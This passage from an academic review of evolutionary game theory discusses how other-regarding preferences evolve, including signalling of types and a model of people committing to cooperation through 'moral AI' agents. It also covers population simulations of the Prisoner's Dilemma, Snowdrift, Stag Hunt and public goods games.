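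A signal's clarity can matter more than its frequency. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare signal can make a strict equilibrium unstable if it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Suppose players in a population of Anns recognise an opponent's type only 10 per cent of the time. To cooperate, a mutant with a weight of 0.195 needs to be only 5 per cent confident that her opponent will cooperate. When she recognises a fellow mutant, there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has recognised her too, so she cooperates. Two such mutants average 1.305 against each other, and the Anns get 1.

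Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that every strict equilibrium remains stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. If one player in 10,000 is a mutant, for example, and a signal doubles the odds that an opponent is one, the chance is still only about 2 in 10,000, too low for cooperation to make sense.

Two other replies are weaker. Herold and Kuzmics suggest thinking of players with different preferences as visibly different, as if they had different genetic codes they could not hide. This clarifies the assumption that preferences are visible but gives no reason to believe it. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players can learn one another's preferences through repeated play, and cite Kalai and Lehrer. But that theorem is about predicting behaviour, and players can predict each other's behaviour while misreading each other's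 preferences. The results for visible types are therefore most convincing where people know each other well or where faking a valuation would do the faker more harm than good.

### A commitment nobody can fake

Ao and Wu apply the method to a signal that selfish players can imitate only by giving up the option to defect. In their model, people play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and sees which kind the opponent chose. They can't see the opponent's type, which is either selfish or a conditional cooperator, who gets a bonus of b from mutual cooperation. A selfish person who chooses the moral AI to look trustworthy gains nothing, because she then has to cooperate.

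With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, conditional cooperators cannot cooperate without AI if they make up less than half the population. With AI, some of them adopt a moral AI whenever they make up more than one sixth. If they are a third of the population, 60 per cent of them adopt it in equilibrium. The other 40 per cent use an unconstrained AI, cooperate with anyone who has a moral AI and defect against everyone else. Selfish people defect against everyone.

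| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 1 | 1.16 |
| Selfish people | 1 | 1.8 |

The moral AI raises the average objective payoff of both conditional cooperators and selfish people, but it helps selfish people more because they can exploit anyone who has committed to cooperate. Both groups earned the same before the AI was available, so selection favoured neither. Once it is available, the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating" because at that point nobody wants it any more and everyone's payoff returns to 1.

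If people see the opponent's choice of AI less reliably, fewer of them want the moral kind, and the decline of conditional cooperators stops sooner. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, it becomes more attractive and the decline goes further. If people may refuse to play, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then earn the same, so conditional cooperators no longer decline. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model does not determine which one a population would reach.

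## Simulations of populations whose valuations evolve

Proofs about selection mostly cover a few newcomers in a population where everyone else is alike. It is harder to prove what happens later, when several types are common and new ones keep arriving. Researchers can study this by simulating a population for thousands of generations.

### How a simulation works

Salahshour and Couzin simulate 10,000 players, each with a weight δ from 0 to 1. Everyone starts with a weight of 0, so the first generation consists entirely of Anns. The program then repeats these steps:

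1. It pairs the players at random.
2. It finds a Nash equilibrium of each pair's effective game. If there is a mixed equilibrium, the players use it, and the program draws an action for each of them.
3. It looks up what each player gets in the objective game.
4. It creates the next generation, giving more offspring to players with higher objective payoffs.
5. Each offspring inherits its parent's weight, except that one in a thousand gets a random weight between 0 and 1 instead.

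Each generation has about ten mutants. In the game with T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, so on average one mutant is an unconditional defector like Ann, one is a conditional cooperator like Ben and eight are unconditional cooperators like Cat.

For a very large population, an equation can replace the simulation. With n possible weights and a mutation rate of ν, the share of players who have a particular weight changes as follows:

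new share = (1 − ν) × old share × (their average payoff / population average) + ν/n

This is a *replicator–mutator equation*. Suppose 10 per cent of players are Bens with a weight of 0.15 and the rest are Anns. Two Bens who play the mixed equilibrium average 2.625 each, and players in all other pairs get 1 each. Bens therefore average 1.16 and the whole population averages 1.02, so the Bens' share rises to 11.4 per cent before mutation. Salahshour and Couzin solve the equation for 400 evenly spaced weights and get nearly the same results as in the simulation.

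Their paper describes step 4 in two ways. In one, the number of offspring is proportional to β × payoff, where β = 0.5 is the strength of selection. But β has no effect here, because it multiplies everyone's payoff equally. In the other, the number is proportional to e^(β × payoff), so a player who gets 5 has 7.4 times as many offspring as one who gets 1, rather than five times as under the first rule. Salahshour and Couzin report that their results hold under both rules.

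### The cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, selfish players defect whenever R is below 5. But in the simulations, cooperation evolves once R is above 4, where conditional cooperators become possible.

When R is below 4, the players between the two thresholds are conditional defectors, and they cannot compete with Anns. With R = 3, for example, a player with a weight of 0.3 gets 0 against an Ann, 2.25 on average against a player with the same weight, and 5 against a Cat. An Ann gets 1, 5 and 5 against the same three opponents.

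Above 4, three types take turns. The payoffs of Ann, Ben and Cat with R = 4.5 show why:

- Bens invade Anns. Both types get 1 from an Ann, but Bens average 2.625 with each other.
- Cats invade Bens. A Cat gets 4.5 from every Ben, while two Bens sometimes defect against each other and average less.
- Anns invade Cats. An Ann gets 5 from a Cat, and two Cats get 4.5 each.

When Anns become common again, Cats decline because Anns give them nothing. Bens lose less because they defect against Anns, so they can start the cycle again.

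Bens do worse than Cats because they fail to coordinate with one another. Salahshour and Couzin say that Cats do better because they don't lose payoff by punishing, but Bens lose to Cats even when there are no Anns left to punish.

If these were the only three types, they would all earn the same when the population was 31 per cent Anns, 16 per cent Bens and 53 per cent Cats. Everyone would then average 3.12, about three times what a population of Anns gets but well below the 4.5 from full cooperation. If players have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, a population near this balance circles it about once every 70 generations. The swings slowly widen, though mutation keeps reintroducing any type that dies out.

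Bens' weights also evolve, towards less altruism. In the mixed equilibrium, others cooperate less with a more altruistic Ben, because a lower chance of their cooperation is enough to make him willing to cooperate. When a Ben with a weight of 0.12 meets one with 0.15, the less altruistic Ben receives cooperation 80 per cent of the time and averages 3.9, while the other receives it half the time and averages 2.4. Selection among Bens therefore favours weights just above 0.1, where two Bens nearly always cooperate and Cats have almost no advantage over them.

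Salahshour and Couzin report that more altruistic players receive more cooperation. This holds when comparing Cats with Bens or Bens with Anns, but not when comparing Bens with each other.

As R rises towards 5, exploiting a Cat becomes less advantageous, so Cats become more common and the average weight increases. In smaller populations, or with fewer mutations, one type can take over by chance, and long periods of high and low cooperation alternate.

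### Snowdrift and Stag Hunt

For the Snowdrift game, Salahshour and Couzin use T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, and vary R. With R = 3, two selfish players in the mixed equilibrium each cooperate one third of the time and earn 1.67 on average. In this game a player with a higher weight does receive more cooperation, up to the threshold of 0.5. The next table shows how newcomers do in a population where everyone has a weight of 0.49.

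| Newcomer's weight | How often others cooperate with her | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 2.48 |
| 0.49 | 99% | 3.00 |
| 0.51 | 0% | 1.00 |

The sharp drop at the end occurs because a player with a weight of 0.51 always cooperates, and the best reply for a player with a weight of 0.49 is then to defect. Selection therefore raises weights only to the threshold. In the simulations, the population settles there and nearly everyone cooperates. Salahshour and Couzin call these players "marginally unconditional cooperators", although with these payoffs the safe position is just below the threshold, where a player is still technically a conditional defector.

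If R is below 3 in this game, two players get more in total when one cooperates and the other defects (5 + 1 = 6) than when both cooperate (2R), so full cooperation is not always the best outcome.

In the Stag Hunt, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and T varies. With T = 2, two selfish players in the mixed equilibrium each cooperate half the time and average 1.5. Someone with a weight above 0.5 always cooperates. Selfish players cooperate with her because they would get only 2 by defecting, so she gets 3 from everyone and can't be exploited. Unconditional cooperators therefore take over the population and remain. If T rises above 3, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma and defectors reappear alongside the cooperators. If T rises above 4, so that T + S exceeds R + P, defectors dominate.

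### Do the survivors see a coordination game?

Salahshour and Couzin conclude that altruistic players solve every strategic problem in these games because they come to see the games as "pure coordination games". But most of the surviving players do not see a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

| Objective game | Surviving players | Game they see |
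|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 4.5 | Anns | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| | Bens | Stag Hunt |
| | Cats | cooperation dominant |
| Snowdrift, R = 3 | weights of about 0.5 | all outcomes worth about 3, except mutual defection, worth 0 |
| Stag Hunt, T = 2 | weights above 0.5 | cooperation dominant |

Only Bens see a coordination game. Cats want to cooperate whatever the other player does, so they have no coordination problem. In the Snowdrift game, a player at the threshold will cooperate with a defector, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium.

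The results better support a weaker claim, that enough altruism on both sides makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Even this does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the Anns keep reappearing.

### Choosing a different equilibrium

Salahshour and Couzin also ran the model with players who choose the payoff-dominant or the risk-dominant equilibrium. They found similar results except in games like Snowdrift.

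Mutation helps explain the Prisoner's Dilemma result. Cats have no advantage over Bens who always cooperate with each other, but mutation creates Cats more often. With R = 4.1, the value at which Salahshour and Couzin show the cycle, the thresholds are 0.18 and 0.2, so random mutation creates 40 Cats for every Ben. Anns can invade a mixture of Bens and Cats once more than about 78 per cent of it is Cats.

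In the Stag Hunt, selfish players who choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium already get 3 each, so they have nothing to gain from altruism. Altruism helps only if players would otherwise fail to coordinate.

Near-universal cooperation in Snowdrift depends on players using the mixed equilibrium. If they use a pure equilibrium instead, one player in each pair cooperates while the other defects, and conditional defectors average 3 with each other. They take over even when R = 4 and everyone would be better off if all cooperated, because a conditional defector gets 5 against an unconditional cooperator, who gets 1. The mixed equilibrium is a reasonable assumption for strangers who have no way to decide who should shovel, but less so for people with a convention about it.

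### Allowing spite

Salahshour and Couzin limit weights to the range from 0 to 1, which excludes spiteful players, whose weights are negative. Spiteful players would add nothing new to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since they would defect just as Anns do, but some of them could undo the result in the Snowdrift game. There, a player with a weight below −0.25 always defects. Players near the threshold of 0.5 would rather cooperate with her than have both defect, so she gets 5 from each of them. With R = 3, players like her could spread until they made up two thirds of the population. Everyone would then average 1.67, the same as the selfish players at the start.

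DiGiovanni and colleagues do allow negative weights in their simulations of games like the fishing example. Their population has only ten members, who usually switch to the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent. In one set of runs, players faced a mixture of two games, one with strong strategic substitutes and one with weak strategic complements. Spite evolved, and it was almost as strong when the first game made up a tenth of the mixture as when it made up most of it. A population may therefore become spiteful because of a small minority of its interactions.

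### Seeing types and living near relatives

The model also assumes that players know each other's weights exactly. With R = 4.1, Ben must be able to tell a defector with a weight of 0.17 from someone like himself with a weight of 0.19. Salahshour and Couzin suggest that reputation or visible cues could provide this information, and they leave imperfect knowledge to future work.

They also ran the model on a square lattice, where each player plays four neighbours and then copies the weight of a nearby player, usually a successful one. This made little difference, with slightly more cooperators, fewer defectors and weaker cycles. For comparison, they simulated hard-wired players who inherit "cooperate" or "defect" instead of a weight. Lattices can help such players because cooperators form clusters and benefit one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hard-wired cooperation evolved when reproduction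 depended on e^(β × payoff), but not when it was proportional to payoff. Players with weights cooperated more than hard-wired players in all three games.

In this comparison, the players with weights choose their actions rationally and also know whom they are facing, while the hard-wired players know nothing about their opponents. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge this and say they wanted to compare their model with a standard one. They add that a comparison with models of reputation would have required recognition on both sides and could have been fairer. The results therefore don't show how much of the extra cooperation comes from rational choice and how much from information about opponents.

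Two older simulations suggest that the information matters. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Grund, Waloszek and Helbing, 2013) uses the same kind of weight, but its players respond to their neighbours' previous moves without seeing their types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it studies (T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1), a player with five neighbours and a weight of 0.2 cooperates if at least four of them just cooperated, while a player with a weight of 0.4 needs only one.

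Everyone in this model starts out selfish and defecting, and mutations usually make offspring more selfish than their parents. Selfishness persists if offspring settle in random places, but altruism can spread within a few generations if they settle next to their parents. The change can start with one unconditional cooperator born among people who are nearly ready to cooperate. A neighbour with a weight of 0.4 starts cooperating too, which leads others to cooperate, and the whole cluster then has more offspring. By contrast, where offspring live hardly matters in Salahshour and Couzin's model, probably because their players can recognise altruists anywhere.

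In *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014), players inherit their own perceptions of S and T instead of a weight. Each of 500 players has three neighbours and learns from experience how often others cooperate. In a mild Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.3, T = 1.3), most players came to see a game in which cooperation is dominant, and none saw the true game. In a harsher one (S = −0.9, T = 1.9), most saw a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kaznatcheev and colleagues argue that no reasonable kind of player would cooperate in this game without a network of neighbours. Salahshour and Couzin's Bens are an exception because they can see types. Neuroscience News reports a recent model by Alexander Feigel and Alexandre Morozov in which cooperation also survives because individuals respond differently to different opponents.

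### Misjudging a public good

In larger groups, players can't withhold cooperation from one person without affecting everyone else. Salahshour studies this problem in a public goods game. Each of g players can contribute 1 to a common fund, which is multiplied by r and shared equally. With g = 5 and r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of her own contribution, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If everyone contributed, each would gain 2.

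In Salahshour's model, players inherit a perceived cost of contributing and a perceived benefit from each contribution, both between 0 and 1, and contribute if the perceived benefit exceeds the perceived cost. The true cost is 1 and the true benefit is r/g. The simulations use 10,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.001, and nobody perceives any benefit at the start.

These perceptions alone hardly raise cooperation. When r is below g, a player who contributes earns less than if she kept her money, and her contribution does not persuade anyone else to give. Cooperation evolves only when r is large, much as it does among hard-wired players.

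Players still perceive the game very differently, because selection acts only on whether the benefit looks larger than the cost. Salahshour finds that the frequency of high ratios of perceived benefit to perceived cost is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the ratio. The ratio of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would follow the same pattern, so this diversity probably results from weak selection.

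### Learning from the group

Salahshour then adds a third inherited trait, s, which measures how much a player adopts the views of others in her group. If A is her own perceived benefit minus her perceived cost, and B is the average of this difference among the others, she contributes when

(1 − s)A + sB > 0

Someone with A = 0.2 in a group with B = −0.3 contributes if s is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the group's pessimism outweighs her own view and she doesn't contribute. Similarly, an optimistic group can lead a pessimist to contribute.

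Cooperation now evolves over a much wider range of r. Cooperation is higher on a lattice, where players also rely more on their neighbours' views. Players who think contributing is worthwhile tend to evolve a high s, while those who think it is a waste tend to ignore the group.

To learn why so many types survive, Salahshour simplifies the model so that perceived cost, perceived benefit and s are each either 0 or 1. This gives eight types, none of which is evolutionarily stable when r is between 1 and g. Three of them are enough to show this instability. A *pessimist* sees only the cost and ignores the group. An *optimist* sees only the benefit and adopts the group's average view. A *follower* sees no difference between cost and benefit and also adopts the group's average view. If that average is exactly neutral, followers are indifferent, and the model averages over all the equilibria, so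 followers contribute half the time.

The table uses g = 5 and r = 3.

| Most of the population | Their payoff | Rare newcomer | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 0 | Follower | 0 among pessimists, 1 in a group of followers |
| Followers | 1 | Optimist | 2 |
| Optimists | 2 | Pessimist | 2.4 |

Followers stop contributing as soon as a pessimist joins their group, so they lose nothing among pessimists. A single optimist persuades a group of followers to contribute, which benefits her too. But one pessimist cannot change the average view of a group with four optimists, so she keeps her money and shares in their contributions. As with Anns, Bens and Cats, each type creates conditions that help another spread.

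### Group size and diversity

Groups of four and five give similar results, but in groups of three, cooperation can evolve even when r is only slightly above 1. One reason is that followers benefit from each other only in groups without pessimists. If a tenth of the population are followers and the rest are pessimists, a follower's groupmates are all followers 1 per cent of the time in groups of three, but only 0.01 per cent of the time in groups of five.

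In groups of three, making contributions more productive can also reduce cooperation. As r rises towards 1.5, optimists who follow the group become more common, which gives pessimists more people to exploit. For r between about 1.5 and 2.7, the types' shares rise and fall in regular cycles. In groups of four or five, the types coexist in a steady mixture. Salahshour attributes this to members of the same type meeting many different combinations of others in larger groups, which makes the types' average payoffs differ less.

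Salahshour also concludes that diversity often harms cooperation when r is low and the temptation not to contribute is strong, but may help when r is high, especially on a lattice. His evidence is that, at low r, players with a continuous range of perceptions cooperate less than players limited to 0 or 1. Cooperation is also higher if players know either the true cost or the true benefit and only their perception of the other quantity evolves.

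The versions being compared differ in more than diversity. In the version with only 0 and 1, players count their own view in the group's average, and those left indifferent by a tie contribute half the time. In the versions where one perception evolves, it can reach 2 instead of 1, so players can be more optimistic. Salahshour relates his conclusion to field studies in which ethnically diverse communities provide fewer public goods, but his players differ only in how they judge the fund and how much they listen to one another.
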